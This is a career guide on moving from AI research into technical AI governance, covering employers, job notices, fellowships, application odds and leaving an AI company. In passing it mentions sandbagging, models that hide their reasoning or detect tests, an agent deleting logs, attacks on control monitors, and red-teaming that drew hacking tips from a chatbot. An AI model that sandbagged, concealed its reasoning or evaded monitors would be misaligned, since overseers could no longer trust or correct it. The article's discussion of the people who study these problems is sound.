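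The UK AI Security Institute's larger budget doesn't guarantee a vacancy either. The institute listed eight openings in October, but its careers page showed no technical vacancies in November. Some staff see the work as a temporary government "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express. Leaders do not always stay; the institute's recruitment page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director.

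Nationality limits the choice further. CAISI employs only US citizens. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and can sponsor visas. However, some of its posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. METR says it can probably sponsor a US work visa.

The EU AI Office has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, and EU staff rules generally limit such contracts to six years. These contracts can last longer than CAISI's appointments and are less exposed to a single election. Nonprofit posts may have no end date but still depend on donors. The August posts at the Alan Turing Institute were fixed-term.

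Jobs in political offices can end for reasons unrelated to AI. British special advisers lose their posts when their minister leaves office, and congressional aides often lose theirs when their member is defeated. Jade Leung was advising Keir Starmer in May 2026, and by the end of November Andy Burnham was prime minister. Career civil servants usually keep their jobs, but may have to explain their work again to a new minister with other priorities.

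AI companies pay more but don't offer much more job security. They can dismiss staff or reorganise a team at short notice, as OpenAI showed when it dismissed three people in October. A well-paid researcher can save enough to cover a gap between jobs.

### Which employer suits which aim

METR and UK AISI are the most obvious choices for someone who wants to build tests. METR's evaluation staff run models on tasks, look for errors in the transcripts and build software to speed up the process. METR acknowledges that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed needed for a formal role in regulation, so a good software engineer could contribute as much as a researcher with new ideas. UK AISI better suits someone who wants to work with security agencies or test several kinds of risk. CAISI offers similar work to US citizens when it is hiring.

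The best employer for a researcher who wants to shape law depends on how far the law has got. A think tank gives a researcher time to develop an idea that no politician has yet taken up. Once there is a bill, a legislative office has more influence over the wording. After the bill passes, the regulator decides what counts as an adequate test and whether a company has done one. The EU AI Office is attractive at the moment for someone who knows how evaluations can go wrong, because its enforcement powers are new and its practices are not yet settled.

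**Influencing a release.** Staff on a preparedness team have the best chance of influencing a release because they see the results early and their analysis goes to the people who make the decision, though those people may overrule them. UK AISI's red team can also get a fault repaired before release, but it can't stop the release. A researcher who would want to explain publicly why a release was a mistake would probably be better off at METR or a think tank.

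## Deciding whether to move and which skills to add

The main case for moving into technical AI governance comes from 80,000 Hours, which exists partly to encourage such moves. One of the harshest cases against it comes from an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, the adviser argues that evaluation work does more harm than good and suggests ControlAI as a better use of people's time. Both have an interest in what researchers decide, so their claims need checking against other evidence.

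### Arguments for moving

80,000 Hours believes governance has far more open posts than people qualified to fill them. This has some official support. When CAISI advertised jobs on its Frontier Assessment team in July 2026, it used a special hiring power for occupations in which NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates". But both CAISI and UK AISI had periods without technical openings in autumn 2026, so a researcher with rare skills might still wait months for a suitable post.

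80,000 Hours also argues that modest technical depth is often enough, and that people in Washington highly value a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. It has made this claim since at least March 2024, when *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* attributed it to unnamed experts working in Washington. The claim is plausible for advisory jobs. For example, a legislator debating rules on open-weight models needs to know that retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes a small fraction of the computation used to build it, and any competent graduate in the field can explain that. Teams that test models or build controls usually want much more technical depth, as their job notices show.

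One argument for moving soon is that officials are writing the rules now. The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August, and the US rule on renting chips dates from November. People who join early can influence definitions that officials will reuse in later rules. However, BIS had to rewrite its first chip rule after about a year, and many rules will probably still need revising in 2028. 80,000 Hours also expects many new regulatory jobs for hardware specialists over the next few years. The timing is therefore a reason to look at the field soon, but not to leave a good research project unfinished.

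### Arguments against moving

Some machine-learning researchers may do more good by staying in research than by moving into governance. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, since its 2024 article still called technical safety research "an extremely high-impact career option". Much depends on how many other people are doing the same work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue of public research, lists only five outputs on making open-weight models resistant to malicious retraining. Reuel and colleagues count this among the open problems of governance, so a specialist in it might help governments more by staying in research than by joining a ministry. However, the short list could also mean that the approach looks unpromising. A capabilities researcher who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has less reason to stay, because they would not regret slowing their old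 project by leaving.

Evaluation may also help the companies it is supposed to check. The ControlAI adviser complains that evaluators use public and charitable money to do AI companies' testing for free. The evaluators' tools could also make models more capable. A developer can train a model on any task that a computer can mark. The methods UK AISI used to get higher scores, such as letting a model summarise a long session and carry on, would also improve a commercial product.

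The extra help is probably small for the largest companies, which have their own testing staff. In 2025, for example, Anthropic was recruiting engineers to build automated tests of whether its models were safe to release (*Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*). The help could be larger for a developer that is further behind. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping their tasks private. A researcher who is still uneasy could choose work with less overlap, such as attacking safeguards or reviewing safety cases.

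The adviser's main objection is that evaluation draws people and money away from getting laws passed. The adviser argues that finding a dangerous ability is pointless unless a law stops the company from releasing the model, and that no such law existed. Commenters on the essay replied by citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators had helped to get such laws passed. One added that legislators find it easier to require testing when there are already organisations that can do it.

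The commenters have the stronger argument now that the European Commission can order a model off the market. But the adviser also wrote that no company had ever had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation, and there is still little evidence that any has. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of its own tests.

The adviser also thinks evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, leaving the public to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. One commenter replied that the burden falls on the public anyway until a law shifts it, citing American drug regulation. Drug makers did not have to prove that their products were safe and effective until 1962, when a new law built on earlier ones after a scandal caused a public outcry. Whichever side has the burden, someone needs to judge the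 evidence, and evaluators are among the few people who can.

A related fear is that evaluation crowds out other kinds of safety research. The counts in Arb Research's catalogue add up to 183 outputs on evaluations and red-teaming, out of roughly 770 listed by research topic. That is nearly a quarter of the total, and slightly fewer than the 200 or so on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Evaluation is therefore a large part of the field, but most of the work listed is on other topics. These counts are weak evidence about crowding out, because the catalogue covers papers and posts, not staff, and omits much of the work on misuse. Each entry also received only about two hours of work, and one organisation found made-up titles in the entry on its own research.

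Crowding is also mainly a concern about safety researchers. When a capabilities researcher becomes an evaluator, no other safety project loses anyone.

### Requirements in job notices

CAISI's July notice covers two grades. The lower grade requires a year of specialised technical experience as part of a team, and the higher requires a year of designing research methods or systems and leading projects. CAISI does not accept education as a substitute, so a doctorate alone is not enough. Unpaid work counts, however, so a candidate could presumably describe their doctoral research as experience. CAISI reads only the first two pages of a résumé, so it makes sense to put that experience before a list of publications.

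The table compares this notice with four others. Two are from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI): *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, and *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, which closed in March. The other two are *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* from OpenAI and *Research Scientist, AI Controls and Monitoring* from Scale, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

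| Post | Main duties | Experience the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, frontier assessment | Evaluate American and foreign models, track AI progress, build testing software, brief officials | A year of technical work in machine learning or software; leadership for the higher grade |
| AI Security Institute, model transparency | Study whether models recognise tests or hide their reasoning; review companies' safety cases | Hands-on research with language models, or strong software engineering; a record of good work |
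| AI Security Institute, risk modelling | Work out how AI agents could cause harm, specify tests, assess countermeasures | Threat models, safety cases or similar analysis; clear writing; deep knowledge of cybersecurity or AI safety |
| OpenAI, threat modelling | Model and forecast misuse and loss of control; explain which safeguards deserve the most investment | Deep experience of threat modelling or risk analysis; a strong grasp of alignment research |
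| Scale, control | Build monitors and ways to halt an AI system, attack them, help set standards | Three years of advanced machine-learning work; published research |

80,000 Hours warns that some governance posts are not very technical. Among these five posts, the warning tends to apply less to government than to other employers, though readers might expect the opposite. Four of CAISI's five listed duties are evaluation, research or engineering. None of the seven duties in OpenAI's threat-modelling post involves writing software, and OpenAI does not list programming among its criteria. For someone who wants to keep building things, the listed duties are a better guide than the employer's reputation.

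In the two UK AISI notices, the risk-modelling team treats hands-on experience with language models as a bonus, while the transparency team requires it. Scientists on the transparency team must also be able to "identify flawed arguments, and poke holes in safety claims". UK AISI accepts blog posts as evidence of good work, which helps researchers whose companies don't let them publish papers.

None of the four employers requires policy experience, but several want people who can explain technical work to colleagues and officials who have it. CAISI's basic requirements include oral communication and "customer service", which it defines to include working with other agencies.

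Some job requirements are firmer than others. UK AISI encourages people to apply to its transparency team even if they are unsure whether they meet the criteria, and Scale gives similar encouragement. CAISI formally requires at least a year of specialised experience, so applicants without it will not reach the hiring manager.

Unlike these jobs, policy work involves writing rules. 80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills as important for it as technical ones, though less important where most colleagues are technical. Nationality can matter too. At the AI Security Institute, people in non-technical posts need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or something similar, but technical staff don't. A Brazilian engineer might therefore be able to test models there but not move to a policy post.

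### Starting from capabilities research

A capabilities researcher knows how developers train models, what happens when they add computation, and how to keep a large experiment running. This knowledge is valuable in evaluation because much of the work is getting the best performance out of a model. Someone who has spent years improving models will quickly notice that a tester set the token limit too low or gave the model a broken tool. Employers recognise the value of this experience. Anthropic, for example, wants significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research for a research job whose experiments inform its Responsible Scaling Policy.

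Machine-learning researchers moving into evaluation usually need to get better at interpreting results. In capabilities work, they can treat a higher score as progress and move on to the next improvement, but an evaluator has to ask whether the model cheated, whether it detected that it was being tested, and what a low score would prove. Reading a few hundred transcripts with these questions in mind is probably better preparation than another machine-learning course.

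Threat assessment is likely to be the biggest change for a capabilities researcher, who may know how much better a new model is at programming but not at which step of a cyberattack most criminals fail. Both UK AISI's risk-modelling team and OpenAI want deep experience that few capabilities researchers have. One way to start is to take a documented attack, write out its steps, and ask a security specialist where people normally fail.

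Inside knowledge of an AI company is an advantage in control policy. Someone who has run large training jobs knows which records the system keeps, which approvals people skip when a deadline is close, and which safeguards would halt work. They may lack the habit of treating the model as a possible opponent. For example, an engineer who sees an agent delete a log file will tend to assume it is a bug, while a control researcher will also ask what the agent would gain by deleting it.

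The same knowledge helps in writing rules, since a capabilities researcher can tell a drafter which numbers companies already record and which they could easily manipulate. The researcher will need to learn how officials enforce rules and how lawyers read them, and should avoid writing today's training methods into a law that has to last for years.

### Starting from safety research

Safety researchers have fewer new skills to learn, at least for research posts. 80,000 Hours notes that technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. Safety researchers also tend to know the literature on deception and loss of control, and they are used to asking how a reassuring result might be wrong. For example, UK AISI's transparency team works on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and on chain-of-thought reasoning that doesn't reflect how the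 model reached its answer. A safety researcher may already have published on both.

But that scepticism does not always extend to measurement. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne suspects that most people in AI safety would struggle to explain exactly why the quality of an evaluation matters. He has no survey to support this impression, but it fits UK AISI's criticism of research on scheming. Mayne first distinguishes showing that a model can do something from showing how likely it is to do it. One striking transcript may be enough for the first but not the second. Safety researchers moving into evaluation may therefore need to learn about sample sizes, comparison groups and human baselines.

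Some researchers will also need stronger engineering skills. UK AISI expects its transparency engineers to write production-quality code and to have worked with language models at scale. Experience with models of more than about 100 billion parameters is a bonus.

In threat assessment, safety researchers often start from the goals a model might have. This helps in assessing loss of control, but not fraud or bioterrorism, where the motives are human. For those threats, they usually lack evidence about real attackers, an estimate of how well those attackers do without AI, and some knowledge of how defenders respond. UK AISI's risk-modelling team works with the national security community to get this information, so a newcomer doesn't need all of it on arrival.

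Control policy is the closest match, because control research already assumes that the model may be working against its developer. The organisation around the monitor is less familiar. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks in an experiment may fail in a company if its alerts wake the same engineer four times a night. Someone has to decide how many alerts staff can handle and who has the authority to stop a training run.

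Someone who drafts rules has to settle for requirements that a company can meet and an inspector can check, such as monitoring every internal session and keeping the records for a year. A safety researcher may want to require proof that a model will never turn against its developer, but nobody can supply that yet. Some safety researchers find this compromise hard to accept, and it is better to discover that before resigning from a research job.

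### What automation does to these skills

Employers are already changing what they want from engineers. UK AISI requires everyone on its transparency team to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of their work, and it favors engineers who have already gotten agents to do useful work. OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its job notice for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, still open in October 2026, includes tracking how close the company is to automating its technical staff.

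Automation may hurt people with modest technical skills first. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, said his whole team was using coding agents and people outside the technical team could now build simple project websites. A policy analyst with an agent may soon be able to run a standard benchmark too. If so, being the person in the office who can write Python will be worth less than it was when 80,000 Hours gave its advice in 2024.

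Skill at deciding what to test and judging whether the answer is right should hold its value for longer. When METR had models design AI evaluations in 2026, its researchers considered none of the results useful. OpenAI wants people who can set priorities "in domains with weak feedback loops", where people find out only slowly whether a choice was right. Such work is hard to automate, partly because it's hard to check how well it was done. But METR's finding covers one task and one year's models, which is too little evidence to plan a whole career around.

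Deep engineering skill still matters. OpenAI wants an "exceptional technical executor" for the self-improvement post, and someone who has never built a testing system will struggle to notice when an agent has built a bad one. A researcher choosing what to learn therefore has more reason to study experimental design and a field such as cybersecurity, and to practise checking agents' work, than to learn another programming framework.

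### A low-cost test of fit

80,000 Hours recommends trying different kinds of work between the technical and policy ends of the field, and suggests that one substantial, widely read analysis can establish someone as a credible voice. The exercise below combines this advice with the skills listed in the job notices. Nobody has shown that it predicts job success, but it is easy to try and includes the parts of the work that researchers are least likely to have tried.

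1. **Reproduce a published evaluation.** It should be small and harmless, with public questions and a model that is still available. Running 200 questions five times at 5,000 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, which would cost $50 at an illustrative price of $10 per million.
2. **Explain any difference from the published score.** If the five runs vary by two points but their average is eight points below the published figure, chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause might be the prompt, the token limit, or the way the original testers counted refusals.
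3. **Write a two-page brief on the result.** It should be for a particular kind of reader, such as a legislator's aide, and should state what the result doesn't show.
4. **Ask someone who works in policy what decision it would inform.** The researcher should not suggest an answer. A good follow-up question is what the reader would do differently if the score were half as high.

Suppose the evaluation measures how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests in English and in Welsh. A civil servant might say the brief would help her decide whether to require bidders for a public contract to test their products in both languages. If she says only that it was interesting, the brief has failed, or the evaluation was never relevant to a decision. It's worth revising the brief and trying a second reader, because one person's reaction may reflect their job more than the quality of the work.

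How the researcher feels about the exercise is as informative as the result. It is a good sign if they enjoyed tracking down the missing eight points, even though the explanation was a dull one about refusals, if they could cut their cleverest finding from the brief because the reader didn't need it, and if they could make a recommendation while admitting what they did not know. People who responded to the reader's confusion by rewriting, instead of blaming the reader, will probably get on well with officials.

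Some reactions to the exercise count against moving. A researcher who kept trying to raise the model's score after the question was settled may be happier in capabilities work. Someone who found it pointless to repeat a published experiment may also be happier there, since much evaluation work consists of running similar tests on each new model. Anyone who would resent doing the exercise for a confidential, unsigned memo should think hard before joining a government institute.

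A mixed result is useful too. Someone who loved the reproduction but hated writing the brief could still do well as an engineer on an evaluation team, where colleagues handle most of the contact with officials. Someone who found the code tedious but enjoyed talking to the civil servant might look at threat modelling or advisory work.

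## Routes into the work and what is known about their results

There are several ways into technical AI governance, and it makes sense to try the quickest first. Writing and publishing an analysis may take a month of evenings, while a policy degree can take two years.

### A published analysis or an internal move

The easiest route to start is publishing an analysis, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Anyone can write one, though people at AI companies may need permission to publish it. The work is unpaid, and it leads most naturally to a fellowship or a research job.

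How much this route helps depends on how the next employer chooses people. UK AISI will consider blog posts. TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, has applicants take their names off their résumés for the first review and asks them not to send papers because its staff would not have time to read them, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. A month or so is a sensible limit for this route. If nobody in the field has responded with money or real encouragement by then, another month of the same probably won't help.

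A researcher at an AI company may also be able to transfer to a team that tests models or assesses threats. They would usually keep their salary, and they already know the company's models and tools. The main obstacles are finding a vacancy and getting their current manager to agree to the move. They could start by offering a few weeks' help with a single evaluation, such as reading transcripts before a release. AI companies don't appear to publish figures on how many people transfer or what they do next, but a job with an outside evaluator or a government institute would be a natural next step. A transfer teaches little about working with officials, and the company still controls what its staff publish.

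### Applying for a job directly

Direct applications suit people whose experience already matches the job notice. The chief scientist of UK AISI joined directly from Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, he says he agreed in December 2023 to join as a research director and started the following April. Within days he was checking technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. His work shifted from spending about 80% of his time on safety cases at first to spending about 80% advising most of the institute's research teams by the end.

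He had expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". Companies still have an advantage in research that needs very large training runs or full access to a leading model's internals. But he thinks their safety teams use a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to try. He is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and starting a nonprofit for alignment research, so two years in government evidently did not end his research career.

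The essay is partly a recruitment notice, since he invites experienced readers to apply for his job. He also writes that much of the institute's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, where outsiders can't check it. Someone who joins as a director will also have a very different experience from a recent graduate.

Xander Davies is a better example for people early in their careers. After attending Harvard, the American computer scientist chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. By May 2026, aged 25, he was leading its red team, according to The Indian Express. The team had recently taken about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. He said that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Few jobs give someone of that age so much influence over a major product. But reporters who visit an institute don't meet the applicants it turned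 down, so his example doesn't show how likely others are to be hired.

### Fellowships

A fellowship pays someone for a fixed period to learn policy work, usually with a mentor. Horizon places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship* describes a fellowship in which people early in their careers work for a member or committee of Congress.

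Other fellows work on AI policy with a think tank. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a programme at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). GovAI, a think tank founded at Yale in 2016, gives the terms of its American and British programmes in *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

The table shows the latest terms as of early December 2026.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
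|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others; a second term is possible | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 a year, depending on experience | People who can work in the US; no policy experience needed |
| TechCongress, early career | January to October 2027 | $6,500 a month | US citizens and some people brought to the US as children; two to six years' experience or a recent graduate degree |
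| IAPS | 22 February to 14 May 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | People in many countries, working remotely; Washington requires the right to work in the US |
| GovAI, Washington | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | $21,000 | People who can work in the US |
| GovAI, London | Three months | £12,000 in summer 2026 | Anyone; GovAI can sponsor visas |

According to Rutgers University, Horizon's salaries are annual rates, so a junior fellow who stays six months earns about $39,000. Horizon adds $17,000 towards benefits. A fellow with a doctorate would normally be paid at the $130,000 rate, slightly above the bottom of CAISI's pay range. TechCongress pays about $65,000 over ten months. An ordinary IAPS fellow in Washington receives $21,000 for 12 weeks, the same as a GovAI fellow there. GovAI's London stipend is worth about $16,000.

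Every programme in the table had closed its latest round by early December. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships┋Applied Track* gives 22 November as the deadline for GovAI's summer 2027 programme. TechCongress next takes applications in summer 2027, for January 2028. Horizon closed its last two rounds at the end of August, so its next deadline will probably be in August 2027. Candidates therefore need to plan well ahead. Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 would train part-time from January, look for a host organisation in April and May, and start work in the summer.

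The selection steps are fairly similar. Horizon uses written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. GovAI has a written application, a 20-minute automated reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview. IAPS sets a written task and a short recorded interview before a live one. TechCongress asks for two essays and a policy memo, then holds interviews of 20 and 45 minutes. It can't give individual feedback on applications because the first review is anonymous.

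The programmes suit different people. Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks, so a recent graduate who wants to join a federal agency would need to look elsewhere or gain experience first. TechCongress warns that its fellows will probably advise on technology policy and will not build products. It also considers political balance, and says it sought up to ten fellows for Democratic offices and up to ten for Republican ones for January 2026. GovAI lets fellows choose their own research topic, which is better for somebody who wants to publish on a specific question, such as how to verify a chip's location.

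One fellowship can lead to another. Severin Field worked as an engineer at Intel and completed MATS, a programme that pairs AI safety researchers with mentors, before joining IAPS. MATS has had a governance stream, and RAND has run a fellowship in technology and security policy. Both are worth considering, but candidates would need to check whether a round is open and on what terms before planning around either.

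For people who can't leave their jobs for three months, Horizon also runs a nine-month remote Career Accelerator with mentoring, training and help with applications, described in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). IAPS and GovAI's Washington programme sometimes accept part-time fellows.

A 12-week fellowship may end before the fellow has found a job. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay by four to 12 weeks. IAPS doesn't say why, but anyone leaving a secure job for a short fellowship should probably save enough to cover several months afterwards.

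### What the acceptance and outcome figures show

GovAI publishes the most useful numbers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 18,000 applications and 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, or about one fellow for every 220 applications. In 2024, GovAI had 9,700 applications and, based on its reported growth, 36 fellows. The ratio of fellows to applications rose slightly, from 0.37% to 0.45%, even though applications nearly doubled.

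These acceptance rates are approximate, because one person can apply more than once and some of the 2025 applications were probably for fellowships in 2026. The director's introduction to the report also gives 74 fellows instead of 81. The true rate could easily be 1% per person, which would still be very low. Horizon, TechCongress and IAPS describe their programmes in detail but don't say how many people apply. IAPS expects to choose up to 45 fellows for spring 2027, but candidates can't estimate their chances from that without knowing the number of applicants.

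A low acceptance rate is also a poor guide to a strong candidate's chances. If half the applicants to a programme spent ten minutes on the form, a careful applicant with relevant experience would do much better than average. AI makes it easier to produce a passable application, which may be one reason application numbers have risen. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI but reminds them that everyone else has the same language models.

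The programmes report their own alumni outcomes, and they count different things.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Number of people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government work | Not given; fellows and alumni together number over 100 |
| GovAI | About 60% had a longer-term AI governance job a year later | Not given |
| TechCongress | Roughly a third each in government, civil society and policy-related industry jobs | 95 or more than 119 fellows, depending on the page |
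| IAPS | A list of employers, including RAND | Not given |

The Horizon and GovAI figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Horizon is one and a half times as effective. Horizon counts any policy job, including work on biotechnology, and doesn't specify how long after the fellowship it measured this. GovAI counts only AI governance jobs held a year after the fellowship, and leaves out people who went to graduate school or into AI safety research. Horizon's fellows may also have spent up to two years in a full-time policy job by the end of the fellowship, which should make the next one easier to get.

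Selection is a bigger problem for all these figures. A programme that picks the best few of several thousand applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose that 60% of a programme's fellows have governance jobs a year later, but so do 45% (an invented figure) of the people who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship might then have raised a typical fellow's chances by 15 percentage points, not 60.

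The programmes could measure this. GovAI already has a database of its alumni's careers, and its work tests presumably give it some way to rank finalists. It could ask the 50 applicants who most narrowly missed a place what they were doing a year later. A programme could go further by drawing lots among the finalists it finds hardest to separate, then comparing those who got in with those who didn't. It would give up little by doing so, since it has to turn some of them away anyway.

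### Secondments and policy degrees

On a secondment, someone works temporarily for another organisation, normally while still employed by their original one. GovAI has seconded staff, part-time and full-time, to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an international policy organisation. It offers secondments to its Research Scholars, who hold one-year posts. This is a small route, since GovAI had 15 scholars in 2025 and hoped for 18 to 20 in 2026. Scholars have gone on to UK AISI, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

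A secondment gives a researcher the government experience that many policy employers ask for, without the risk of leaving their current job. It is difficult to find an employer who will agree to one. A secondment from an AI company also creates conflicts of interest that one from a think tank mostly avoids.

A policy degree is the slowest route and may be the most expensive. It can be worth it for somebody who needs a new professional network or a student placement in government, but it doesn't guarantee a job. One former software developer in Canada has published a frank account of taking this route. The developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years in software, and took a master's in international affairs, partly funded by scholarships, to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer wrote a thesis on how states could prepare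 for an AI crisis, regularly sent a senior civil servant summaries of safety research, and finished with a summer placement in government.

A year after the placement ended, the developer had not had an interview. They had applied for every government job they could find that seemed related to technology policy, including some advertised only internally, and for jobs at organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. They blamed a shortage of posts in Canada, public spending cuts and their lack of policy experience. They had no good answer to a question on one application form about the most important AI governance work they had done.

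The developer was most puzzled that people in the field had kept telling them they sounded highly qualified. Such encouragement is weak evidence, because it is easy to give and may come from someone who has never hired anyone. It is more useful to ask someone who does the hiring, "Would you interview me for this job, and if not, why?"

The developer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, because they enjoyed the degree far more than programming. They urge others to look for a survey of many career changes rather than rely on this one case. Still, accounts like this are valuable because programmes have little reason to publicise them.

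### The odds of getting an offer

If each application has the same chance *p* of success, and the results are independent, then after *n* applications:

> chance of at least one offer = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If each application has a 5% chance of success, 20 applications give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), and 14 give a slightly better than even chance. At GovAI's rate of 0.45% per application, 20 would give less than a 9% chance.

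"Independent" here means that one rejection doesn't make another more or less likely. But many rejections have the same cause. If a candidate isn't a US citizen, 20 agencies that require citizenship will all turn them down. Lack of experience can have nearly the same effect, as it may have for the Canadian developer.

Suppose that half of all candidates have a problem that rules them out everywhere, and the other half have a 10% chance with each application. The average chance per application is still 5%, but 20 applications now give a random candidate only a 44% chance of an offer, because half of candidates will fail however many times they apply. For a candidate who doesn't know which group they are in, each rejection is evidence that they are in the first.

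| Rejections so far | Chance that the candidate has the problem | Chance that the next application succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.1% |

The numbers are invented, and few real obstacles rule somebody out completely, but the example shows why "just keep applying" can be bad advice. After ten rejections in a row, it is usually worth putting off the next five applications and using that time to find out what is wrong.

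The stage at which candidates are rejected is the best clue to what they should change. Someone who never gets an interview probably has a problem with eligibility, experience or how their résumé describes that experience. Someone who fails the work tests needs to practise the work, perhaps by writing timed memos and asking an official to mark them. Someone who has reached three final interviews is probably close, and should change little apart from how they interview.

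A candidate's next step should depend on what is holding them back. Someone whose nationality rules them out of CAISI could try UK AISI's technical posts, GovAI's London fellowship or a remote place at IAPS. Someone who lacks policy experience could look for a part-time programme or a short project for a civil servant, so that their next application can include work that somebody has used. If the problem is location, moving may help more than sending ten more applications from the same city, but moving without an offer is risky and many people can't afford it.

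It also helps to decide when to stop before starting, since that is harder to judge calmly after a long series of rejections. For example, a researcher might set aside six months' savings and agree with a friend to return to research for a year if 15 applications lead to no interviews.

### Are people scarce, or posts?

Horizon agrees with 80,000 Hours that qualified people are scarce, at least in government. In its 2026 call for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, reposted by Opportunity Desk, Horizon describes a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity as a consistent bottleneck. Candidates who have competed for a place at GovAI, or found no technical vacancies at UK AISI or CAISI, may doubt this.

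Both can be true, because a shortage of expertise doesn't always create a job. A ministry may badly need someone who can read an evaluation report but have no money to hire them. CAISI's budget limits its hiring in the same way. The Canadian developer made the opposite mistake of assuming that because the need was clear, somebody must be paying people to meet it.

The people who apply may also not be the people employers need. The Rapid Response programme wanted experienced professionals who could start in the executive branch as soon as possible. Few of the recent graduates who apply for research fellowships could fill such a role, however able they are. A citizenship or clearance requirement narrows the field further. An agency can therefore receive 500 applications and still struggle to fill a post.

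The type of work matters too. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the field's most sought-after people. GovAI started this track in 2026 because of that demand, which suggests that it believes the claim. But it doesn't publish separate application figures for these jobs, and they might be as competitive as research because people without a technical background can also apply.

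One technical researcher who made this change had worked on protecting language models from attack. In 2024 they moved overseas to help run an AI safety group in Cambridge, after almost turning the job down. A year later they were managing staff, hiring and events at a larger research organisation, and considered the move the best career decision they had made. They believe that research training was more valuable because it was rarer among applicants for such jobs. That is plausible, but people are more likely to recommend a risky career move if it worked out for them.

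The claim that talent is scarce is most credible, on current evidence, for experienced people who are eligible for a particular post and can start soon. It is a poor guide for beginners deciding whether to leave their job. Employers could settle much of the dispute by publishing, for each vacancy, how many applicants met the requirements and whether the post was still empty after six months.

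## Leaving an AI company for a public or independent post

A researcher who leaves an AI company to test or regulate its models usually still owns shares in the company and must still keep its secrets. It's best to find out before resigning how the new employer treats both, because mistakes can be expensive and, in a few cases, criminal.

### Shares and the date of leaving

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages. Someone who resigns normally keeps their vested shares and loses the rest.

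Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how much the date can matter. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He left Anthropic after four months, but equity there starts to vest only after six, as Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports. Suppose a company grants $1.2 million of shares over four years, vesting monthly after a six-month wait. Someone who leaves after four months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after six gets $150,000. (These figures are invented.)

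Coxon told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. This makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, but he still has equity in OpenAI, a direct rival. If he joined a public testing body, he would have a financial conflict of interest over OpenAI and would need to declare his recent job at Anthropic.

People with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, should also check how long they have to use them after leaving. The deadline is often 90 days. A private company may restrict when and to whom they can sell the shares.

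### What former staff can say

A confidentiality agreement usually outlasts the job, so a tester who remembers a weakness in a former employer's monitoring can't simply put it in a report. It is safer for the testing body to ask the company for the information officially. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

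A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind, and threatened in its documents to take away the vested equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

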